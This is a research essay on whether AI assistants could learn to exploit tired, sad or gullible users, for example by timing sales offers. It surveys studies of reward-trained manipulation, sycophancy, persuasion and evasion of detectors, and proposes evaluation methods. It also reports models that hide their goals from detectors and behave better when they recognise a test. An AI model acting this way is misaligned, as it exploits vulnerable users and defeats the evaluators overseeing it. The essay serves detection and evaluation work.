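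Ordinary tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) would have missed the targeting, because the model that had learned to exploit 2% of users did no worse on them than the original model. The model's written reasoning was not a dependable warning either. A version trained with 10% gullible users almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, although it quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate users for their own good.

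### Rewards from approval, sales and time

Training on real users' approval has since had similar, milder effects. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company believed that the ratings and other changes had together weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. It also found that the assistant's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse. It did not report whether the model treated susceptible users differently.

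Meta trained a model to earn the heart emoji that users of its assistant can attach to a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also began saying goodbye for no reason. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model had learned to try to bring about a moment when users are more likely to leave a heart, rather than wait for it.

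Training a model to maximise the time users spend chatting could teach it to express romantic interest, especially to users who show signs of responding to it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy a conversation may be more likely to flirt.

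In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write product pitches that simulated customers preferred. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4% for one model and from 2.3% to 2.6% for the other, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Real people also preferred one trained model's pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. The models could not have targeted anybody because they were given information only about the product, not the customer.

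### Users who say they are sad or distressed

A model can learn to treat sad users differently without being rewarded for it. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content, then trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They asked the warm and original models questions about general knowledge, medicine, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

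The final version of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that models trained to be warm were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user expressed sadness, the gap grew by 60%, to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. The 60% figure corrects the 2025 version, which described the gap as nearly doubling with sadness because it used a lower starting figure of 6.8 points.

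Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is the cause in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three smaller models on a larger set of similar conversations and found that the original replies did about as much harm as the warm rewrites. They attribute the harm to the mismatch between casual training conversations and factual tests. Ibrahim and colleagues had run a comparable check by rewriting the replies in a cold style, which did little or no harm. The mismatch might explain the overall drop in accuracy, but it does not explain why sad users got more wrong answers and angry users did not.

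Nobody profited from these extra errors. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to sell customers an option that the model would not have recommended on its own. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. For example, one message said "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight", while the other said the customer felt calm. The researchers counted how often the model's reply used that sentence as a reason to take the option or to pressure the customer into taking it.

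Distress raised this rate by 6.7 percentage points across nine open models and by 19.4 points in the newest Gemini model tested. Money worries had a larger effect in both cases. Two recent GPT models showed no significant increase for either.

The instructions came from a prompt, so the models exploited distress without being trained to. A model trained with a sales reward would start with this tendency, so training would not depend on the behavior first appearing by chance. But each customer wrote only once, so the models could choose what to say but not when to say it.

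### From kinds of user to tired hours

None of these experiments varied the time of day or the user's fatigue. The models learned to respond to descriptions of a person's character, or responded to explicitly stated feelings. Both are clearer cues than slower typing at 1 a.m.

Weak cues make it harder for a model to learn to target susceptible users. With the imaginary detector from earlier, only 31% of the flagged users were tired, so 10.6% of flagged users would accept the offer, compared with 10.1% of the rest. This reduces the original two-point difference to about half a point, and a company would need to make roughly 46,000 offers to each group to detect it reliably. A large company could do that, since Meta trained its heart-predicting model on a million examples. But stronger influences on sales, such as what the user is working on, could easily obscure the difference.

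An assistant needs only the current conversation to make an offer when a user seems tired. It would then stay quiet in the morning and make offers at night, which could look like waiting for a better moment. Learning to actually hold back a morning offer for a better chance later is harder.

The assistant would need memory across sessions to know that this user tends to come back late and worn out. It would also need to be able to delay an offer. An assistant that only answers messages can hold an offer back but must wait for the user to return, while one that can start conversations can choose when to make the offer.

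To learn when to approach a user, a model would also have to be rewarded for its earlier decision to wait, so that a sale at 1 a.m. reinforced saying nothing at 10 a.m. Most of the experiments by Williams and colleagues covered only one or two replies. When they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Han and colleagues found that later outcomes, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to predict from a model's replies, though they name user retention as a future training target. Developers are already training models for longer tasks. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught.

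Waiting must also raise sales. Suppose the assistant may make only one offer, which 10% of users would accept now and 12% would accept when tired. Waiting then raises sales only if more than 83% of users come back tired. If 17% accepted when tired, as the longer laboratory task would imply, the threshold would fall to 59%. Notification software avoids most of this difficulty because it scores each hour directly and does not have to learn to wait from a sale many hours later.

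### Would ordinary safeguards prevent it?

The best evidence that safety training could prevent such targeting comes from OpenAI's models. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini promoted the hidden goal in 67% of replies when simply told to pursue it. The newer GPT-6.1-sol did so in about 2% at most, however the instruction was worded. A model that will not push a product against the customer's interest is less likely to learn when to push it. However, nobody has tested whether that reluctance would survive further training on sales.

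Written rules also help, but they can have side effects, and models don't always follow them. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, found that an instruction to be factual made all eight models less sycophantic, but also made most of them colder towards users who deserved sympathy. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* misrepresented products despite being told not to.

Companies can also notice bad behaviour and reverse it. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after completing its release. But users could see the flattery, whereas someone who gets a polite offer at 1 a.m. has no way of knowing that the assistant didn't make it to rested users.

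Filters and human reviewers face the same problem because they usually judge one conversation at a time. The filter that missed discouraging remarks about New York would be even less likely to flag an honest offer at the normal price. Two of the researchers behind the 2024 experiments, now at OpenAI, have since helped develop a more realistic check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in real conversations. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. It could reveal that a model had become pushier, but it does not track whether the model makes a user no offer in the morning and then makes one that night.

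A product rule could be more effective if it kept the model from choosing when users see offers. Ordinary software could show offers on a fixed schedule or at random, and the developer could leave sales out of the model's training. But a model trained on users' approval could still learn to recommend the upgrade as friendly advice when users tend to be grateful for it.

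## How much timing could add to AI persuasion

Chatbots can already change people's minds without timing their messages. Recent experiments have measured how large this effect is and how much it grows when the chatbot has information about the person. None of these experiments studied tired or late-night users separately, so the gain from timing can only be roughly estimated.

### What chatbots achieve without timing

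The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with people who had no such conversation. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, it raised agreement by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some strategies taken from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

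Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message the same model wrote. A brief offer at 1 a.m. is more like the written message than the conversation.

AI models can now persuade people better than skilled humans can in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The advantage seems to come from how much information the models provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to replies as short and slow as a debater's, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received coaching. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude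 Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

These people had agreed to take part in a study and stayed for conversations that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot in more ordinary use, randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

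The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, and part of the difference may reflect how rarely that happened. An assistant selling an upgrade can raise the subject itself, but it can't make the user spend ten minutes discussing it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk for this reason. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not carried over to the real world.

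### What knowing the person adds

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalisation. Some models received the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it, while others were trained on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the effect of an ordinary persuasive conversation, and no method added more than one point. One or two extra factual claims were associated with about the same increase as the average for personalisation.

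Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found larger effects. They had ChatGPT and an earlier model write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities or moral values, and tested the messages on 1,788 people. Messages that matched the reader had a significant advantage in 20 of 33 tests. In the most realistic experiment, 297 people saw an advertisement for a weekend in Rome that was either generic or written for their most pronounced personality trait. Those who saw the personalised version first said they would pay $117 more for the trip. But the same method did not reliably increase what people would pay for Nike trainers, and in a preregistered experiment, matching improved people's ratings of the messages without reliably raising what they would pay.

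Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found a message, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion. Many of the Matz tests also compared a message written for the reader's personality with one written for the opposite personality. A well-matched message can win that comparison without being better than a good generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised conversations with unpersonalised ones that were already persuasive. Even the unpersonalised models could respond to whatever the person wrote, which leaves less for background information to add.

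In an earlier study, Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to people's demographic details. Teeny and Matz warned against treating that as proof that personalisation fails. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), and pointed out that they had described their result as a possible lower bound. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality, though this is again a rating rather than a change of mind.

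If the small estimates are right, an assistant that rewrote its offer for a tired user would gain very little, even if it always knew who was tired. It could gain more if the larger estimates are right, but those come from tailoring messages to stable traits. Matz and colleagues based some of their advertisements on personality tests that people had taken six to nine months earlier, and the scores had barely changed. Tiredness data is out of date by the next morning, so an assistant would have to detect tiredness again each time.

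Neither estimate sets a limit on what timing could add. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, note that targeting depends on people responding differently from one another to the same message, and researchers dispute whether they do. Timing could work even if everyone responded in much the same way, as long as each person was easier to persuade at some hours, such as 1 a.m., than at others.

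### Chatbots that respond to a passing state

In the closest experiment so far, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to work out the person's state and adjust its tone. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07.

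The measurements may not have caused the difference, because the chatbot received either both the data and the instructions or neither. With both, it also asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions, which might be more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. Giving the chatbot someone else's measurements with the same instructions would help show whether the measurements mattered. The experiment also didn't vary when the chatbot made its case, only what it wrote.

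None of these AI persuasion studies reports among its main results whether people were easier to persuade when they were tired, in a low mood or up late. Wei and colleagues measured mood, but as a possible effect of the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues asked people about their impressions of the model, their knowledge of AI and their trust in it. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, and found that the models' advantage over humans varied reliably only with people's initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue. They also checked for fatigue in the human persuaders, who were no less effective after several conversations, but this result doesn't show whether tired listeners are easier to persuade.

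Reanalysing such data by the hour would help only a little, because Hackenburg and colleagues opened their study for a set four-hour period each day and people chose when to take part. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for studies of how persuasion develops over time in real use. Such studies would at least reach people at a wider range of hours.

### A rough calculation

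Suppose an assistant offers a free trial that becomes a paid subscription, and that users are tired in 10% of sessions. The assistant can make the offer in any session or only when a detector flags the user as tired. With the imaginary detector described earlier, about 31% of flagged sessions involve a tired user. The gain from timing is then:

gain = (share tired among flagged sessions − share tired among all sessions) × (agreement when tired − agreement when rested)

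The table applies this to two assumptions about how much tiredness matters.

| Assumption | Agree when rested | Agree when tired | Offer in any session | Offer only when flagged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small effect | 20% | 22% | 20.2% | 20.6% | 0.4 points |
| Large effect | 18% | 50% | 21.2% | 27.8% | 6.6 points |

The small effect corresponds to a *d* of 0.07, the average in the three large replications of ego depletion. The large effect is based on the rates at which rested and sleep-deprived students signed a false statement when first asked. If tiredness instead had the same effect as the longer laboratory task, about 30% of tired users would agree and the gain would be about 2 points.

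A perfect detector would add 1.8 points under the small assumption and 28.8 under the large one, but the seller loses more than three-quarters of that gain to false alarms.

The large assumption also doesn't fit ordinary evenings, because people who have been awake all night are unlikely to make up 10% of an assistant's sessions. If they make up 1%, the same detector would be right about only 4% of the sessions it flagged, and the gain would shrink from 6.6 points to 0.9. The small assumption is therefore a better guide to what a seller could expect from an ordinary late night, though nobody has measured how such a night affects people's responses to real offers.

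Offering the trial only when the detector flags a session would raise the rate of agreement but reduce total sign-ups. In 1,000 sessions, offering it every time would produce 202 sign-ups under the small assumption, while offering it only in the 260 flagged sessions would produce about 54. Under the large assumption, the totals would be 212 and 72. Waiting for a flag makes sense only if offers are limited, for example because each one annoys people or because the company allows only one per user.

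### Repeated offers and large numbers

Repeating an offer could easily add more sign-ups than timing it well. Under the small assumption, about 80% of users refuse the first offer. If a second offer persuaded one in 190 of them, it would add as many sign-ups as the detector does. An assistant could also combine the two methods. If it offered a small purchase once a week, always in a flagged session, it would sell each user about 0.2 more items a year than if it ignored tiredness. That is more than 200,000 extra sales a year per million users.

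The average effect can also be small when the effect on a few people is large. If tiredness raised agreement from 20% to 60% in one user in twenty and had no effect on the rest, tired users would agree 22% of the time on average. For the susceptible users, making the offer only in flagged sessions would raise agreement from 24% to about 32%. An assistant with a long memory could identify them from earlier purchases, much as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to treat 2% of its simulated users differently. The same people would then be harmed repeatedly, while the average effect across all users looked negligible.

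### Inattention and regret

The calculation assumes that tired users read the offer. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Tiredness could make users less likely to read an offer but more likely to accept it if they do. Suppose all rested users read the offer and 20% sign up, while 10% of tired users dismiss it unread and 22% of the others sign up. In total, 19.8% of tired users would sign up, so the assistant would get slightly more sign-ups by asking in the morning.

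Inattention may be a particular problem for chatbots that persuade by supplying information. In the 2026 study, the models' replies averaged 294 words, which a user at 1 a.m. may not finish. But someone who only skims a long list of claims may take its length as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why replies with more claims are more persuasive, but their data can't separate it from the others.

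Users may also change their minds the next day. If 10% of the rested users who sign up for the trial cancel before paying, 18% of all rested users remain as customers. Among tired users, 22% sign up, but the seller would keep fewer of them as customers if more than about 18% of those who signed up cancelled. The elaboration likelihood model gives some reason to expect a higher cancellation rate among tired users, since attitudes formed without much thought tend to fade sooner.

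AI persuasion in general fades considerably. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People who had been asked to donate received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

A subscription renews even after the persuasion has faded, so what a seller gains from timing may depend more on how easy it is to cancel than on how many extra people sign up at 1 a.m.

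## How evaluations could detect timed requests

A single conversation contains almost no evidence that a request was timed. If an offer made at 1 a.m. has the same wording and price as one made at 10 a.m., an evaluator can detect the timing only by comparing when the model makes offers with when it doesn't. Most existing tests of manipulation examine how a model asks rather than when.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

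Akbulut and colleagues published the most thorough of these tests in March 2026. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after either chatting with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or reading a set of one-sided flip cards. In the chats, the model had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards a riskier investment fund. One of the two versions of the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics.

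Afterwards, participants made choices that seemed to cost them money. They could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake a bonus on their investment plan, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and debriefed everyone at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity, which is how often a model attempts manipulation, and efficacy, which is how far it changes what people think and do. They calculated propensity as the share of replies containing at least one of eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, or false urgency. They measured it only in the policy chats, where 30.3% of replies contained a cue when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people. Both had a larger effect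 than the flip cards on three of the four measures of opinion and behaviour.

The results were different for the other subjects. In finance, both versions again beat the cards on three measures, and the orders to manipulate helped on only one of them. In health, the model with orders changed more people's minds than the cards did, while the model with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a finding about late-night offers in one country might not hold in another.

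Some cues may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had disparaged other groups. These correlations are weak evidence, because the model may have used more cues on people who resisted, and the researchers did not correct for the number of cues they tested. The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned. It supports Akbulut and colleagues' conclusion that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy and that evaluators need to measure both.

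The two measures could differ even more for timed requests. A polite offer at 1 a.m. contains none of the eight cues, so it would not count as manipulation, however well it worked. A model could also target tired users and gain nothing from it. The experiments could not detect either possibility, because each participant had one session, the model had to argue its case in that session, and nobody varied the hour or how tired participants were.

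### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks are cheaper because they use fixed prompts or simulated users instead of people. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all now old, with 660 single prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. One category, user retention, covers attempts to build a false friendship with the user. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover nagging through push notifications and could not systematically test the private instructions that companies give their chatbots. A company could use either to make offers late at night.

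Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models talk to a simulated user for four turns in each of 1,000 scenarios, then scored them on 15 manipulation strategies. Four of the five most capable models had the highest scores, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, so manipulation does not have to increase with ability. The simulated user's personality and weaknesses stayed fixed over the four turns, so the models had no better moment to wait for.

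The largest of these benchmarks, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), measures the effects of AI on users more broadly. It tested ten models on 809 measures in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for such behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that tests of single replies miss patterns that build up, such as repeated encouragement of dependence, but their own conversations last six turns and cover only a single sitting.

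*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that act for a user, includes retention offers, which companies make to keep customers who try to leave. The paper reports finding no earlier test of such offers. Because the customer's attempt to leave triggers them, these offers reveal little about whether a model would wait for someone to get tired.

### Why one conversation is not enough

Jiang and colleagues, who gave models hidden instructions to sell, also tested whether an outsider could detect exploitation from the conversation alone. They trained small language models to distinguish sales pitches that used a customer's distress, money worries or similar disclosures from ordinary sales talk. The best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%.

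These detectors learn to recognise sentences that use the customer's situation as a reason to buy, such as "Considering how tight things are right now", but a timed request contains no such sentence. Jiang and colleagues also tried to distinguish pitches that came from an operator's hidden goal from the model's own advice. A detector trained on cases where the model pursued its goal openly did no better than chance when the model hid its goal and gave only plain facts.

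Users are unlikely to notice either. In the experiment reported in *AI Watchdog*, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used scripted manipulative tactics. They could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a scripted tactic. A polite offer at an awkward hour would be even harder to recognize as manipulative, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an assistant does not time its requests.

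### Paired conversations

The simplest way to look for timed requests is to run two versions of a conversation that differ in one detail. The timestamp could read 10 a.m. in one version and 1 a.m. in the other, or the user could write "I'm exhausted" instead of "I'm wide awake". The model's instructions include a sales goal but make the offer optional, and the evaluator counts how often the model makes it in each version. Changing the hour and the remark separately shows which of them the model responds to.

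The tests by Jiang and colleagues are the closest precedent. They first asked each model for its recommendation 20 times without a sales goal and kept a scenario only if at least 80% of the clear answers agreed. They then told the model to promote the other option, so that the sales goal was not simply good advice. They also ran every pair of messages without a sales goal and subtracted any difference from the one they found with the goal. A timing test needs the same subtraction, because a model might mention the upgrade more often to tired users even if nobody had told it to sell.

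The number of conversations needed depends on how much the offer rate changes. With an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual approximation is:

conversations per version = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ is the share of rested conversations that contain an offer, and *p*₂ is the same share for tired conversations. For a rise from 10% to 12%, the sum in brackets is 0.09 + 0.1056 and the squared difference is 0.0004, which gives about 3,800 conversations per group.

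| Offers to rested users | Offers to tired users | Conversations per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

Even the 10%-to-12% test is feasible, since Jiang and colleagues collected around 40,000 replies from each model. But 3,800 replies to the same script would show only how the model handles that script. Spreading the test over 540 scenarios, the number Jiang and colleagues wrote, would take only seven replies per version of each scenario. The formula treats all conversations as independent, so an analysis that compares the two versions within each scenario may need fewer replies.

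A paired test can show that a model makes more offers when the user seems tired, but because each conversation in the test is separate, it cannot show whether the model would hold back an offer in the morning to make it that night.

### Simulated users who come back

Detecting that kind of waiting requires users who return over several days and an assistant that remembers earlier sessions. The evaluator could give each simulated user a hidden schedule of rested and tired sessions and let the model make that user one offer, in any session it chooses. If a third of the sessions are tired and tiredness doesn't affect the model's timing, about a third of its offers will fall in tired sessions. Roughly 400 simulated users would be enough to distinguish that share from 40%.

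The order of the sessions has to be random. A model might wait until it has more information about a user before trying to sell anything, and if the sessions with a tired user tended to come late in the week, this delay would look like exploitation of fatigue. The user's tasks should be equally varied whether or not the user is tired.

Researchers have already built some of the tools, mainly for studying mental health risks. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) put 30 simulated people through three controlled patterns of distress, in conversations of 16 turns. *SimAI* (2026) simulated 42 vulnerable users whose behaviour changed over long interactions with three well-known models. A timing test would vary the simulated users' tiredness instead of their distress and give the assistant a sales goal.

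Keeping a simulated user in the intended state is difficult. *TurnFlow* (2026) found that a language model playing a user freely could drift from the scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time. Its simulator uses fixed rules to decide what the user does next, and the language model only writes the words. In a timing test, the rules would make the user tired on Tuesday night and rested on Wednesday morning, whatever the assistant said.

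Simulated users' messages may still be unrealistic. These users usually run on models trained to be assistants, and *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) examines how this training can carry over into the role of the user. An assistant playing a tired person might politely announce its tiredness in every session, whereas a real person might just write shorter messages. That would make the tiredness much too easy to detect.

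Simulation can also change how the tested model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative cues more often with synthetic participants than with real ones. *SimAI* recommends checking results from simulated users against experts playing the same roles and, where it is ethical, against real conversations. Until someone runs these checks for timing, a simulated week can show that a model will wait until a user is tired, but not how often it would do so in practice.

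### Audits of real logs

Companies have timestamped records of real conversations. For every user who writes both early and late in the day, an auditor could compare how often the assistant made unprompted offers at each time. Comparing users with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between users, which can be large. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), programming made up 8.9% of conversations among the most active users of Bing Copilot, compared with 5.1% among the least active.

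The same person also changes over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual users' conversations and found that their topics became more varied and that they turned to ChatGPT more for sensitive subjects such as mental health. An auditor who compared a user's mornings in January with their nights in June could mistake this change for an effect of the time of day. The sessions being compared should therefore be only days or weeks apart.

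Time of day is a poor measure of fatigue, so Andersson and colleagues stopped comparing nurses' decisions by hour and instead compared tired and fresh nurses during the same part of the afternoon. An auditor could similarly compare 1 a.m. messages from a user who has just opened the app with 1 a.m. messages from the same user after four hours of working in it. If the assistant makes more offers after the long sessions, time of day can't explain the difference.

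An assistant might suggest upgrades more often on long nights because of the user's work. Those may be the nights with a deadline, when an upgrade would be more useful. An audit of logs can find suspicious patterns and measure how common they are, but it cannot establish what caused them. Outsiders also can't easily run one, because the logs belong to the company and contain private conversations.

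### Random delays in a live service

A company can get stronger evidence by randomly delaying some of the assistant's offers. Whenever the assistant decides to make an offer, separate software either sends it immediately or holds it until a randomly chosen later session. Health researchers use the same logic in micro-randomised trials. If the assistant picks moments when users are easier to persuade, the offers sent immediately should sell better than the delayed ones.

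If timing raised agreement by 0.4 percentage points, the earlier estimate for a small effect of tiredness, the company would need about 150,000 offers in each group to detect it in the sales figures. For the large effect of 6.6 points, it would need about 660 in each group.

The delays also allow a quicker test of whether the assistant targets tired users, regardless of whether those users buy more. Evaluators can compare users' states at the moments the assistant chose with their states at random moments. Suppose users are tired at 25% of the chosen moments but 10% of the random ones. Even with the imaginary detector from earlier, about 400 offers in each group would be enough to reveal the difference.

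Small live studies are too short for either test. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) examined an assistant that started two check-ins a day for two weeks, producing 336 conversations. Even if half of those had contained an offer, each group would have had fewer than 100.

Delaying an offer can change its relevance as well as the user's state. An offer of paid backup is relevant when the user has just recovered a lost draft, but it may seem random by the next afternoon. The company should therefore start with offers that do not depend on the conversation, such as a discount on an annual plan. It should also compare cancellations and refund requests, since regretted purchases are better evidence of exploitation than extra sales. It should keep the results out of the model's training, because otherwise the model will learn when users are most likely to buy.

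### False alarms and a control

A model can make more offers to tired users without responding to their tiredness. Suppose it offers the upgrade in 20% of conversations about job applications and 5% of all others, at any hour. If job applications make up a fifth of a user's daytime conversations and three-fifths of their late-night ones, the offer rate rises from 8% by day to 14% at night. This difference could easily mislead an audit of logs, but it cannot arise in a paired test, because the topic stays the same.

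Tired users may also bring up the upgrade themselves. Someone who writes "isn't there a faster way to do this?" at midnight is practically asking about it. Evaluators should count offers made in reply to such questions separately from unprompted ones.

Even with the same topic and no question from the user, a model might suggest more things of every kind to someone who seems tired, simply because it is trying to help. The best check is whether requests that serve the operator change more than requests that serve the user:

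extra shift = change in operator-serving requests − change in user-serving requests

In this invented example, the user-serving request is a reminder to save a copy of the draft.

| | Rested user | Tired user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model offers the paid upgrade | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Model suggests saving a copy | 10% | 15% | +5 points |

The extra shift is only one point, so most of the increase in offers reflects a general tendency to make suggestions. If the reminder had stayed at 10%, the extra shift would be the full six points and much harder to excuse.

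A suggestion to go to bed would be a bad control because a considerate assistant should make it more often to tired users, and this would cancel out a real increase in sales offers. Reminders to save a copy have a milder version of the same problem, because tired people make more mistakes.

Evaluators could address this by keeping the request the same and changing who benefits. In half of the conversations, an instruction would say that the operator earns money from one of two similar products, and in the other half it would name the other product. If tiredness makes the model recommend whichever product pays the operator, the needs of tired users cannot explain it. Jiang and colleagues' method would need added conversations in which the goal agrees with the model's own advice, because they only set goals that contradicted it.

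Adding the control means the test needs more conversations. If requests would otherwise appear in 10% of conversations, detecting an extra shift of two percentage points takes about 7,400 conversations in each of four groups, or nearly 30,000 in total.

### Models that recognise tests, and code outside the model

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that stops its undesired behaviour during an evaluation and resumes it afterwards.

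If a model avoids making offers when a prompt looks like a test, a paired test is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. Both versions look equally artificial, so the model would avoid making offers in either. The exception is when the sign of tiredness looks planted. If a user adds "by the way, I am very tired and cannot think clearly" to a question about fonts, the model may hold back only in that version, and would then seem to protect tired users.

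Evaluators can reduce the problem by putting the time of day where the product normally puts it and by showing tiredness through typing errors and repeated questions. They can also start from real conversations, with the users' permission, and have the model write only the next reply. If a model makes no offers to tired users in tests but many appear in the company's logs, the tests have failed to detect the behavior.

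If a separate program chooses when to show an offer and the model only writes it, tests of the model alone would not detect the timing. Evaluators would have to test the whole product, for example with accounts that follow the same script for several weeks, some in the morning and others after midnight. They should also ask the company what information the program receives and what it is designed to increase.

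Jiang and colleagues suggest platforms could require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their assistants. If the register included timing rules, one such as "show after 11 p.m." would be easy to find. The register would not help detect timing that a program had learned from past sales. Finding that would require the company's data or a test.

### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two prohibitions that might apply to timed requests. One concerns systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", a list that does not include passing tiredness. Under the guidelines, the vulnerabilities of other groups fall outside this prohibition, and so does loneliness, because anyone may experience it. The same reasoning would exclude tiredness at 1 a.m.

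The European Commission says temporary unemployment may count as a specific social or economic situation, so the temporary nature of tiredness is not what excludes it. If the user struggling with job applications is out of work, an assistant that exploited their unemployment could fall under the prohibition, but one that exploited only their exhaustion would not.

The other prohibition covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It is more likely to apply to timed requests because, according to the guidelines, manipulative techniques often exploit "situational factors that make individuals more susceptible to influence". A late hour could be such a factor. No human has to intend the manipulation, so a habit the model learned in training could qualify.

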